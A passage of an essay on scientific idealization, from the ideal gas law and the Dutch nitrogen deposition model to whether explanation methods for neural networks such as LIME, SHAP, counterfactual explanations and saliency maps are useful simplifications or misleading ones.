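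The gas law is an unusually easy case, because each correction is a separate term that physicists can add or remove. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice objects that scientists can't divide many of their best models into an accurate part and a distorted part. If Rice is right, they can't apply Strevens's rule to those models, because they can't tell which factors they have distorted. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) offer a partial solution. They argue that philosophers have set too strict a standard for undoing an idealization, and that physicists can check a model by relating it to a somewhat more realistic one without correcting every false assumption.

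### What the falsehood contributes

Philosophers agree that the ideal gas law is useful, but disagree about whether the false assumption behind it contributes to that usefulness. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, thinks it does. Strevens's rule permits scientists to drop irrelevant details, but Elgin argues that they ought to drop them, because too much information hides patterns. For example, the same pair of equations describes how the numbers of foxes and rabbits, or of cheetahs and gazelles, rise and fall together. A full account of how each species breeds would hide what the pairs have in common. Similarly, Elgin argues that people who are given the whole virial expansion for a gas when they need only its first term will wonder what the other terms are for.

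Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that scientists may distort even difference-makers, the factors that affect a result, if they are studying something else. For example, biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinite population, which removes genetic drift, the chance changes in a population's genes. A biologist studying drift could not make this assumption, but Potochnik accepts it for studying selection even where drift affected the result, as long as drift did not swamp selection.

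Potochnik applies this to gases whose pressure differs moderately from the ideal value, such as the carbon dioxide in 2.5 liters. Someone who wants to know why the pressure in a sealed container rises on a hot day can ignore a 4% error, but an engineer who needs the pressure to within 1% cannot. Strevens could accept this example, because he describes Boyle's law as approximate, and a 4% error may make no difference to an approximate relationship. They disagree more clearly about drift, since drift did help to cause the result.

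Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that the false assumption adds only convenience. They argue that it makes the calculation easier and the irrelevance of the forces easier to notice, but that physicists could learn the same things from the virial expansion with more work. They add that the assumption leads to true conclusions only where it gives nearly the same result as the more accurate account.

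Sullivan and Khalifa also imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. These people reach a true belief through the story, but Sullivan and Khalifa think the story itself has no value as a source of knowledge.

The carbon dioxide example supports their third step. The derivation assumes that molecules don't interact, and it is exactly the same for 25 liters as for half a liter. In both cases it suggests that the forces between molecules don't matter, which is false for half a liter. A physicist needs a measurement or a more accurate theory to tell the two cases apart, because the assumption itself doesn't show the difference.

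The second step is less secure. Doyle and colleagues, who include Khalifa, had earlier argued that the falsehood contributes to understanding. They point out that physicists need another idealization to get from the virial expansion to the ideal gas law, in which the volume and the number of molecules grow to infinity while the density stays fixed. This may not defeat Sullivan and Khalifa's argument, since they require only approximate truth. Doyle and colleagues also find that the simple derivation shows more clearly that the forces are irrelevant, while the virial derivation shows more clearly why they are.

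The example from Doyle and colleagues that is most difficult for Sullivan and Khalifa is liquid helium, whose atoms interact strongly. Physicists who treat it as a gas of non-interacting atoms predict that it will change into a new state at 3.3 K. Real helium does change, at 2.17 K, into a superfluid that flows without friction. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but Doyle and colleagues say that the more accurate starting point does not yield this prediction. The false assumption seems to have been more than a convenience, although it took an experiment to show that the predicted change was real.

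Sullivan and Khalifa accept that people may be unable to understand a phenomenon through a model they can't follow, but they don't count ease of reading as knowledge. The dispute therefore has little effect on whether to give someone the simple model. Both sides can recommend it for the gas in 25 liters, but neither would recommend it to someone who needs the pressure in half a liter.

### The Dutch nitrogen model

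*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts the gas law with an idealization that failed. Nitrogen compounds from farms and traffic settle on the land and can damage protected nature. Before approving a new road or farm building, Dutch authorities calculate how much nitrogen it would add to nearby reserves. Their model counted nitrogen from roads only up to 5 kilometers away, but counted nitrogen from farms over much longer distances. Sullivan writes that the modelers did this to simplify the computation, and that the shortcut put too much of the blame for pollution on farms and too little on highways.

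Sullivan dates the road model to 2021, but papers of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, show that the government adopted it in 2006. It also had purposes besides saving computation. A minister told the Tweede Kamer that the ministry preferred it for traffic because it accounted for noise barriers and the height of the road. The model for other sources did not, because its developers had designed it for stationary sources such as chimneys. The road model's technical description contained a warning against using it over arbitrarily large distances.

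The 5-kilometer limit therefore partly reflected where the model could be trusted. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that it did not mean no road nitrogen landed farther away. But when officials added up the nitrogen from a new road, they counted only what landed within the limit, which gave the same total as assuming that none landed beyond it.

Another answer to the Tweede Kamer explains that the limit applied to calculations for single projects. It also covered the traffic that new farms, houses and factories would attract. The unfairness to farms therefore came from how officials compared projects, because they counted a highway's nitrogen only near the road but followed a farm's own emissions much farther. A written answer from the Tweede Kamer (2020) cites a television report that called the limit a "calculation trick" for widening highways during the country's nitrogen crisis.

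In January 2021, the Netherlands' highest administrative court ruled on a plan to extend and widen highways near Arnhem. The court said that European law requires a complete picture of the nitrogen reaching protected areas, and that it was unclear whether the calculations gave one (Raad van State, *Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren*, 2021). It told the minister to justify the plan better or change it. That July, the cabinet decided on a single limit of 25 kilometers for all sources, including roads, as the minister later told the Tweede Kamer.

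Nitrogen travels farther than 25 kilometers, so the new limit is also a false assumption. But the Raad van State (2023) upheld it in April 2023. According to Agraaf's *Afkapgrens van 25 kilometer voor stikstofneerslag blijft overeind*, the court found that the new calculation used the best scientific knowledge, and that the minister had answered the objections with reports from two research institutes.

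### What separates the gas law from the nitrogen model

The most important difference is how much the distorted factor affects the result. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules barely affect the pressure. But how far nitrogen travels from a road directly affects how much of it reaches a nature reserve, the quantity the Dutch authorities were trying to calculate.

Both models had a known range of validity, but this helps only if people stay within it. In *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, Jones treats idealizing conditions as limits on where a law applies. On this view, the ideal gas law isn't false about carbon dioxide in half a liter, because the law doesn't apply there. But officials used the road model's results to judge the effects on reserves both inside and outside its limit.

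Whether a false assumption is acceptable also depends on whether anyone can correct it and see how much the answer changes. Physicists can do this by adding B/V to the gas law. Dutch officials could have estimated the road nitrogen beyond 5 kilometers with the model used for other sources, but the ministry argued that this would be less accurate. Even a rough estimate might have shown whether the missing amount was large enough to matter.

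Finally, the people who use a model need to know what is false in it. Elgin gives the example of diagrams that draw the Earth's orbit as a long, thin ellipse. The real orbit is almost a circle, so the drawing would badly mislead a reader who took it literally, but not one who knows that it shows only the type of curve. Similarly, someone comparing a farm's nitrogen total with a highway's would have needed to know about the 5-kilometer limit to see that the two totals covered different distances.

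## What separates an idealized explanation of a network from a deceptive one?

Many explanations of neural networks are simplified models with false assumptions. Critics think these explanations are misleading in the same way as the Dutch nitrogen model, whose shortcut gave an unfair comparison, but defenders think they can be useful despite their false assumptions, as the ideal gas law is.

### Rudin's charge

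When a model is too complicated to follow, a company may train a second, simpler model to imitate it and present that model as an explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that such explanations "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, and nobody would need the original.

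This argument works against a simple model that gives an output for every input, because such a model either always agrees with the original and can replace it, or sometimes disagrees. The argument doesn't work against an explanation that only leaves things out. For example, the statement "A has no effect on the output" is completely true of the toy network, but it can't replace the network.

Rudin also objects that an explanation that agrees with a model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%. She argues that users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, so they can't trust the model either. This standard seems too strict in general, since people sensibly use weather forecasts that are wrong at least that often. But people find out the next day whether a forecast was right, whereas someone who receives an explanation of a network may never find out whether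 it was.

Her most serious objection is that an explanation can get the outputs right for the wrong reason. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model, which adds up a fixed amount for each factor, to COMPAS's scores. This model gave some weight to race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and might not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it could have helped the linear model approximate a more complicated use of those two factors. If so, ProPublica's explanation has the same error as Summary 2 of the toy network, which names A when the network uses D.

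Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For important decisions, she would rather use models that people can follow without a separate explanation. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. But nobody has a comparably simple replacement for a large language model, so people who want to understand one still need explanations.

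### How LIME explains one prediction

Much of the debate concerns LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME explains one output at a time, in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some of the parts removed. For a photograph, this means turning patches gray.
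3. Run the network on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of parts, K.

The fitting step looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over all copies z of: weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here, f(z) is the network's output for a copy z, and g(z) is the linear model's output for the same copy. The result is a short list of parts, each with a number giving how much it raised or lowered the output.

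LIME can reveal real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new examples correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Anyone could check this finding by counting words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

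LIME works less well on the toy network. Suppose A, D and C are words that a message may contain, and the network's output is on for a message that contains A and D but not C. LIME removes words but never adds any, so it tests only four versions of this message. In all four, the output is on exactly when D is present. The linear model "output = D" therefore fits perfectly, and LIME produces Summary 1 without ever testing a message that contains C.

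Now suppose the message contains all three words, so the output is off. If LIME tries each of the eight possible versions once and divides a version's weight by four for every missing word, the best linear model is 1.28 − 0.6 × D − 0.6 × C, where A has a coefficient of zero.

| D | C | Network's output | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0 | 0.08 |
| present | missing | 1 | 0.68 |
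| missing | present | 1 | 0.68 |
| missing | missing | 0 | 1.28 |

This explanation is useful for messages close to the original. It correctly implies that removing either D or C would switch the output on. But it also implies that removing both would push the output even higher, when in fact that would switch the output off again.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a network's outputs vary in a complicated way even among similar inputs. They suggest showing the user how well the linear model fits the altered copies. This would help with the message that contains all three words, where the fit is poor, but not with the message that lacks C, where LIME's measured fit would be perfect.

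### Fleisher's reply

The philosopher Will Fleisher defended methods like LIME in 2022. He accepts that the simple model calculates its outputs differently from the network and sometimes gets them wrong. But the ideal gas law has the same faults, and people still learn about gases from it. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a short statement of his view, says that LIME's falsehoods keep the explanation simple, remove unimportant information and draw attention to the causes that matter. He adds that the right idealization depends on the audience.

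This defense relies partly on Strevens's idea that a deliberate falsehood can signal what doesn't matter. According to Fleisher, LIME does this when it grays out most of a photograph.

But physicists set the forces between gas molecules to zero because there is evidence that they don't matter, while LIME leaves things out for other reasons too, and the reader can't tell which reason applies. In the toy example, A gets no weight because it has no effect, but C gets none because LIME never tried it. If K is ten, the eleventh most important patch of a photograph turns gray however much it matters.

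Fleisher concedes that it is easy to make a simple model that is just false, and that successful uses of these methods may be rare now. His reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that such explanations can never help anyone understand a network, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does.

### Sullivan's four phases

Sullivan, who contrasted the gas law with the nitrogen model, offers a four-phase framework for checking particular explanation methods. A method can fail at any phase, or because one phase doesn't fit another.

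In the first phase, researchers state the method's purpose. An explanation may be meant to help engineers understand a network, help an auditor find bias or tell a rejected applicant what to change. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to establish trust, a goal Sullivan considers ambiguous. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, so an explanation could build trust without making the network understandable.

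Next, researchers identify the kind of idealization they use and justify it. Sullivan assumes, for the sake of argument, that explanation methods aim at minimalist idealization, which may distort only what makes no difference. That assumption seems fair to LIME, whose users want to know which parts of an input made the difference.

In the third phase, researchers turn that aim into testable rules. In the fourth, they check what readers take from the result and whether readers know it is an idealization. A method can pass every technical test and still mislead people at this point. For example, a company might produce several explanations of the same decision and show customers only the most agreeable one, a practice Sullivan calls "explanation hacking".

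### Three rules for a fair simplification

Sullivan proposes three candidate rules for the third phase. In her notation, b is the network, e is the explanation and ∀ means "for every":

- Same outputs: ∀x b(x) = e(x). For every input x, the explanation gives the same output as the network.
- Elimination: ∀Y ⊂ I, b(X − Y) = b(X). X is the set of all the parts of an input, and I is the set of parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any selection Y of those parts leaves the network's output unchanged.
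- Probability: ∀x P(rule(x)) > t. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t, such as 95%.

The same-outputs rule is a demand for perfect output agreement. To apply elimination to the toy network, someone first has to decide what "removing" an input means. One choice is to switch it off. A stricter choice is to try it both on and off and require the same output each time. This table compares the two earlier summaries with the full rule, "it outputs D, reversed when C is on":

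| Test | Summary 1: "it outputs D" | Summary 2: "it outputs A, reversed when C is on" | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, ordinary data | 99% of inputs | 100% of inputs | 100% of inputs |
| Same outputs, all eight inputs | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Elimination by switching off | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Elimination by trying both values | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Summary 1 treats A and C as irrelevant. Switching them off changes the output only when C was on, so the summary passes whenever C was off. Summary 2 treats D as irrelevant and fails whenever D was on. Under the stricter version of the test, both summaries always fail, because reversing C or D always reverses the output.

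Elimination can reveal that Summary 2 names the wrong input, which the same-outputs rule cannot do on ordinary data. Elimination could also have been used to test ProPublica's conclusion. Explaining a COMPAS score by race alone would treat age and criminal history as irrelevant, but removing them would probably change the score.

Elimination doesn't catch explanations that include irrelevant factors. For example, "The output depends on A, D and C" passes automatically because it treats none of these factors as irrelevant, even though the output doesn't depend on A. Strevens's own test avoids this because it keeps only the smallest set of factors that still produces the result.

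Sullivan thinks the probability rule would often be too weak, because people usually want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one. She suggests it could be suitable for finding faults or bias in a model, but the toy network shows a danger in using it this way. With a threshold of 95%, Summary 1 passes on ordinary data under both the same-outputs rule and elimination by switching off, even though it doesn't mention C, the rare condition an inspector would most want to find.

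### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

SHAP, a popular alternative to LIME, uses a method from game theory for dividing credit. It starts from a comparison input, adds the parts of the actual input one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change each part makes to the model's output.

In the toy network, suppose the comparison input has everything off and the actual input has everything on. If D is turned on before C, D switches the output on and C switches it off again. If C is turned on first, they swap roles. Each therefore gets an average credit of (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0. A also gets zero, because it never changes the output. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, because the output is off for both inputs and the credits must sum to zero. But a reader who takes a zero to mean "no effect" will wrongly conclude that D and C don't matter.

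Sullivan concludes that both LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealizations. She cites a study in which the best method agreed with the original model on only about 85% of inputs, and LIME often did worse. She also cites experiments in which Slack and colleagues built models that caused LIME and SHAP to hide the most important input. LIME's altered copies of an input often don't look like real data, so a model can detect them and behave differently.

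The agreement figures are direct evidence that the methods break the same-outputs rule. The evidence on elimination is weaker, because Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it, and a model built to fool LIME doesn't show how often LIME fails on models that nobody has tampered with.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would reverse the output, such as "you would have received the loan if your debt had been $5,000 lower". Its supporters argue that it can't be false, because they can run the changed input through the network and see the result. Sullivan replies that somebody still has to choose which change to report. When A and D are on and C is off, either switching D off or switching C on would reverse the toy network's output. An explanation that reports only one of these changes is true but leaves out something important.

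Counterfactual explanations can also serve two conflicting purposes: explaining a decision and advising the person it affects. If the main reason for a rejection was the applicant's race, an explanation of the decision should mention it, but advice would leave it out because the applicant can't act on it. Sullivan accepts this omission if the company presents the result as advice, but the result becomes misleading if the company presents it as the reason for the decision.

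Good advice also depends on facts outside the network. Suppose A means "has a job" and D means "has regular deposits", and people who get a job start receiving deposits. The network ignores A, but a rejected applicant who got a job could still be approved, because the job would change D. Summary 2 would then be good advice even though it is wrong about the network. To give reliable advice, a method needs a causal model of the applicant's world, and Sullivan reports that most methods don't try to build one. She makes a possible exception for one method that uses probabilities to allow for incomplete causal knowledge.

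### Using several methods together

Sullivan suggests that several methods might succeed together where each fails alone, as weather forecasters use models that contradict one another. Each method could then meet a less demanding standard, and fooling all of them at once would be harder. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

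The toy network supports this idea. When A and D are on and C is off, LIME finds only D, but a counterfactual search that changes each input on its own also finds C. The choice of methods matters, though, because SHAP, with everything off as its comparison input, gives D all the credit, just as LIME does. Someone who used only LIME and SHAP might take their agreement as confirmation, even though neither method had tried turning C on.

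When methods disagree, someone has to interpret the difference. With all three inputs on, LIME gives D and C weights of −0.6 each, while SHAP gives them zero. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. Sullivan notes that nobody has a general rule for combining such results, and that several explanations at once can confuse readers. She therefore thinks the approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

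### Does deception need a deceiver?

Sullivan contrasts successful idealizations with "deceptive" explanations, which need not be intended to deceive. Many philosophers would object to this use of the word. James Mahon's survey *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson, who defends a version of this view, uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

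Carson also considers a looser definition, under which deceivers need only lack the belief that what they convey is true. In one example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under the looser definition, Michael has deceived her, even though he did not believe the bridge was dangerous.

People can deceive without saying anything false. Mahon's survey includes an example from Jennifer Saul, who also holds that deception must be intentional. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", he used the present tense, intending people to believe that there had never been one. Similarly, a company could truthfully say that a picture marks "the pixels with the highest scores", hoping customers will think those pixels are the reason for the network's decision.

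Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defend a much broader view of deception, in which it can be unintentional and includes letting someone remain without a true belief. Critics answer that leaving people ignorant is different from deceiving them. By the critics' standard, Summary 1 doesn't deceive readers who know it is incomplete, but it gives a false belief to a reader who takes it for the whole rule.

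Biologists need a definition of deception that doesn't mention intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species, then eat the males that respond. The females surely don't have intentions about what the males believe. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) presents a definition by Brian Skyrms that covers such cases. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and senders systematically gain from it while receivers lose.

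Skyrms measures the information that a message m carries about a state of the world q as log₂(P(q given m) ÷ P(q)). Suppose half of the networks that reach a reviewer are sound, but 80% of those with a convincing explanation are. If a particular network is unsound, its convincing explanation lowers the probability that it is unsound from 50% to 20%. That gives log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or −1.32 bits, and the negative value means that the explanation misinforms the reviewer.

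The same explanation is right four times out of five, so the reviewer might be glad to have it. Martínez raises a similar objection to Skyrms's definition of deception in *Deception as Cooperation*. When two parties have fewer signals than situations to report, some signals will misinform, even if the arrangement gives equal weight to both parties' interests. Martínez shows that Skyrms's definition counts some of these cooperative arrangements as deceptive. Explanations of networks can face the same problem because a short explanation can't distinguish every case.

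Artiga and Paternotte drop the requirement that one side gains and the other loses. They also point out that deception doesn't always involve a signal. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, just looks like seaweed. On their account, a trait is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming others. Krstić defends a similar definition, under which something is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies this definition to people and argues that a victim's mistake is no accident if the other person's behavior had the function of misleading, even if that person didn't intend to deceive.

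### A method that survives because it convinces

Suppose a company tries several explanation methods on an image classifier and keeps the one whose pictures its reviewers find most convincing. Nobody designed the method to mislead, and nobody checks whether the pictures match what the network does. In fact they don't, and the reviewers approve a faulty network. The definitions give different verdicts:

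| Definition | Is the method deceptive? |
|---|---|
| Traditional | No, because nobody knows that the reviewers' belief is false |
| Carson's looser version | Only if staff want the reviewers to believe the pictures without believing them themselves |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Yes, but so is any honest mistake that spreads a false belief |
| Skyrms | Yes, if the company regularly gains from such mistakes and the reviewers lose |
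| Functional | It depends on why the company kept the method |

The functional definition needs the most care here. The company kept the method because its pictures convince people. Accurate pictures can also be convincing, so misleading people was a side effect rather than the company's reason for keeping the method.

The case would be different if the company had first used a method that revealed the fault, failed to get approval and then switched. The reviewers' false belief would then help explain why the company uses the new method, just as the males' mistakes explain why *Photuris* females still imitate the flashes. The same could happen across an industry without anyone planning it, if companies whose explanations reveal faults lose business to companies whose explanations don't.

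Research on which explanations people find satisfying can also help anyone who wants to fool them. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people tend to trust explanations too much, so they can be misled by output that follows the field's own best practice.

*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) uses "deception" for both unintentional cases, which come from a method's limits or from human factors such as bias, and intentional ones, in which people fabricate, conceal or manipulate explanations. The paper also describes a gray area in which people know a method's limits but ignore or exploit them.

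The company's deception in the example is unintentional at first. If an engineer then reports that the pictures don't match the network and the managers keep using them, the deception moves into the gray area. Outside auditors would struggle to tell this from a choice made in good faith, as Tekkesinoglu notes, because the pictures are the same before and after the report.

The harm to reviewers is the same whether or not anyone proves intent, so an explanation can be called misleading without that proof. Intent matters when deciding how to respond. Better tests and training could help a company that made an honest mistake, but one that already knows about the problem may need a penalty.

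### Where the comparison with science weakens

One objection to Fleisher's defense is that if nobody fully understands a network, nobody can check an explanation of it against the truth. He answers that scientists are in roughly the same position, since they know about climate change and the evolution of bats only through models. But an engineer can inspect every part of a network and rerun it as often as necessary, while a biologist can't rerun evolution with one factor removed. A company that has the network therefore has less excuse than a biologist for leaving its explanations untested.

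Even so, a complete test is often impossible. If an explanation treats 40 patches of a photograph as irrelevant, there are about a trillion ways to remove some or all of them. An engineer can try only a sample, which in practice means using the probability rule. People outside the company may not be able to run the network at all.

Explanations of networks also tend to be much narrower than idealizations in science. The ideal gas law leaves out the details of particular gases to describe what they have in common, whereas LIME distorts the network's overall behavior to describe how it behaves near one input. Sullivan wonders whether this is a new kind of idealization, a "hasty generalization", and says researchers would have to justify it.

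It can be difficult to decide what counts as near. Physicists can calculate how thin a gas must be before they can ignore the forces between its molecules. LIME's users have no comparable theory, so they choose how quickly a version's weight falls as words go missing. In the toy example with all three words present, dividing a version's weight by four for each missing word gave D and C weights of −0.6. Dividing by two would give −0.33, and weighting all versions equally would give zero. The reader would get a different idea of how much D and C matter, even though the network and the message would be the same.

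Finally, the ideal gas law works well partly because its users have usually studied enough physics to know where it fails. The reader of a LIME explanation may be a doctor or a loan applicant who has never heard of a linear model. That reader has no reason to suspect that LIME only tests removing words, or that it lists at most K of them. In the toy example, adding the line "LIME did not test the effect of adding words" would warn the reader that something like C might exist.

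## Why can a saliency map look right and still be wrong?

A saliency map can highlight the bird in a photograph even if the network didn't use the bird to reach its answer. Some popular methods come close to outlining the main object in every photograph, no matter what the network does. Viewers still tend to take a highlighted bird as evidence that the network used it.

### From gradients to pictures

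LIME finds important patches of a photograph by removing them. Many other methods use gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel's brightness changes:

gradient for pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here, xᵢ is the pixel's brightness and S is the network's score for one class, such as "bird". A computer can find the gradients for all the pixels at once by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the layers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the plain gradient map, which displays these numbers as an image. Plain gradient maps are usually noisy, and later methods produce cleaner ones:

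- Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back. Many neurons, like the toy network's Both neuron, output zero instead of a negative number. Whenever a negative gradient reaches such a neuron, this method replaces it with zero.
- Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which holds many coarse grids that each record where some pattern appears in the image. It multiplies each grid by its average gradient, adds the results and drops any negative totals. This gives a soft patch of color instead of fine lines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that patch by the Guided Backpropagation map to add detail.
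- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often plain black, and gradually turns it into the actual image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness.

With b for the baseline, x for the actual image and α for the fraction of the way from one to the other, the formula for Integrated Gradients is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)] dα

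The toy network shows how much these methods can disagree. D and C are the brightness values of two pixels, and each can now be anything from 0 to 1. If D is 1 and C is 0.6, the Both neuron's value is 0.6, and the output is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4.

- Plain gradient: each pixel adds to the output once through its own neuron and subtracts from it twice through the Both neuron. Both gradients are therefore 1 − 2 = −1.
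- Guided Backpropagation: the gradient that reaches the Both neuron is −2, so the method replaces it with zero. This leaves +1 for each pixel.
- Integrated Gradients from a black baseline: the Both neuron stays at zero until D + C reaches 1, which happens 62.5% of the way along. Each gradient is 1 up to that point and −1 after it, so the average is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. Multiplying by the brightness of each pixel gives 0.25 for D and 0.15 for C.

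| Method | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | 0 | 0.4 |
| SHAP, black baseline | 0.4 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient shows that making either pixel slightly darker would raise the output. Guided Backpropagation gets the direction wrong because it discards the Both neuron's contribution. Integrated Gradients and SHAP correctly divide the output of 0.4 between the pixels, each by its own rule, but neither result shows how a small change to a pixel would affect the output.

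### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. They tested this on Inception v3 and on smaller image classifiers trained to recognize handwritten digits or clothing. They replaced each network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps for the same images after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others as trained.

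A second test used new networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency method produces the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the method can't be explaining how an image's content relates to its label.

The researchers compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two check whether the maps rank pixels in the same order of importance, one counting the plus and minus signs of the pixel values and the other ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. For reference, comparing a gradient map with a random pattern gave scores of almost zero on all four.

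| Method | Effect of the tests on its maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Large changes | passed |
| Grad-CAM | Clear changes | passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change with random weights; still marked most of the digit after training on shuffled labels | failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change with random weights | failed |
| Integrated Gradients | The object's outline remained, but the signs changed | mixed |

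In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands. Guided Backpropagation gave practically the same map for this network as for one with completely random weights.

Integrated Gradients had mixed results partly because, with a black baseline, it multiplies gradients by pixel brightness. Black pixels score zero whatever their gradients, so a white digit on a black background keeps its outline even if the gradients are random.

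Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector doesn't use a neural network, but its output looked strikingly like the Guided Backpropagation maps. A simple network with one layer of filters shows how edges can get into a map. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the same neurons are on around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, different neurons are on, so the gradient changes. A viewer who sees a neatly outlined bird may then think the network answered "bird" because of the outline.

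### Why some methods redraw the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backpropagation approximately copies the input image if a simple network has random weights and enough filters. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network compares with each patch of the image.

Suppose a patch has two pixels, with brightness 2 and 1, and the network has eight filters that point in evenly spaced directions. Only four respond to this patch: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients, so it can only add these filters. With equal weights, the sum is (2.4, 1), which is close to the patch. The plain gradient adds some filters and subtracts others, so it produces noise instead of a copy.

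This argument is the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. In both trained and random networks, the plain gradient maps differed much more between classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. In another test, a tiny alteration to a picture of a panda made a trained network label it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly did.

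A trained network filters out some parts of the image, especially patches without edges. The map that Guided Backpropagation produces looks clear because it is largely a copy of the photograph without those parts, so the object stands out from the background.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in methods that send a quantity called relevance, instead of the gradient, back through the network. In several of these methods, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in positive shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each sends two-thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one-third to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on one output neuron, and an explanation of "dog" with all of it on the other.

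| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

After five layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of positive shares converge like this under fairly general conditions. For one photograph, a method of this kind gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Among the methods they tested that modify backpropagation, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP don't converge this way, though they may have other faults.

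Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used. The bug kept the Guided Backpropagation maps the same even when the layers nearest the image were randomized. So the maps do depend on those early layers, but they barely depend on the final ones, which distinguish a cat from a dog.

Sixt and colleagues suggest some reasons why few people had noticed these problems. Nobody has a correct map to compare with, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Standard test sets also label only one kind of object in each picture, so researchers using them rarely discover that a method can't tell two objects apart.

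### Objections to the random-network test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods may have failed the tests because of the pictures used. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may happen to do so too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly.

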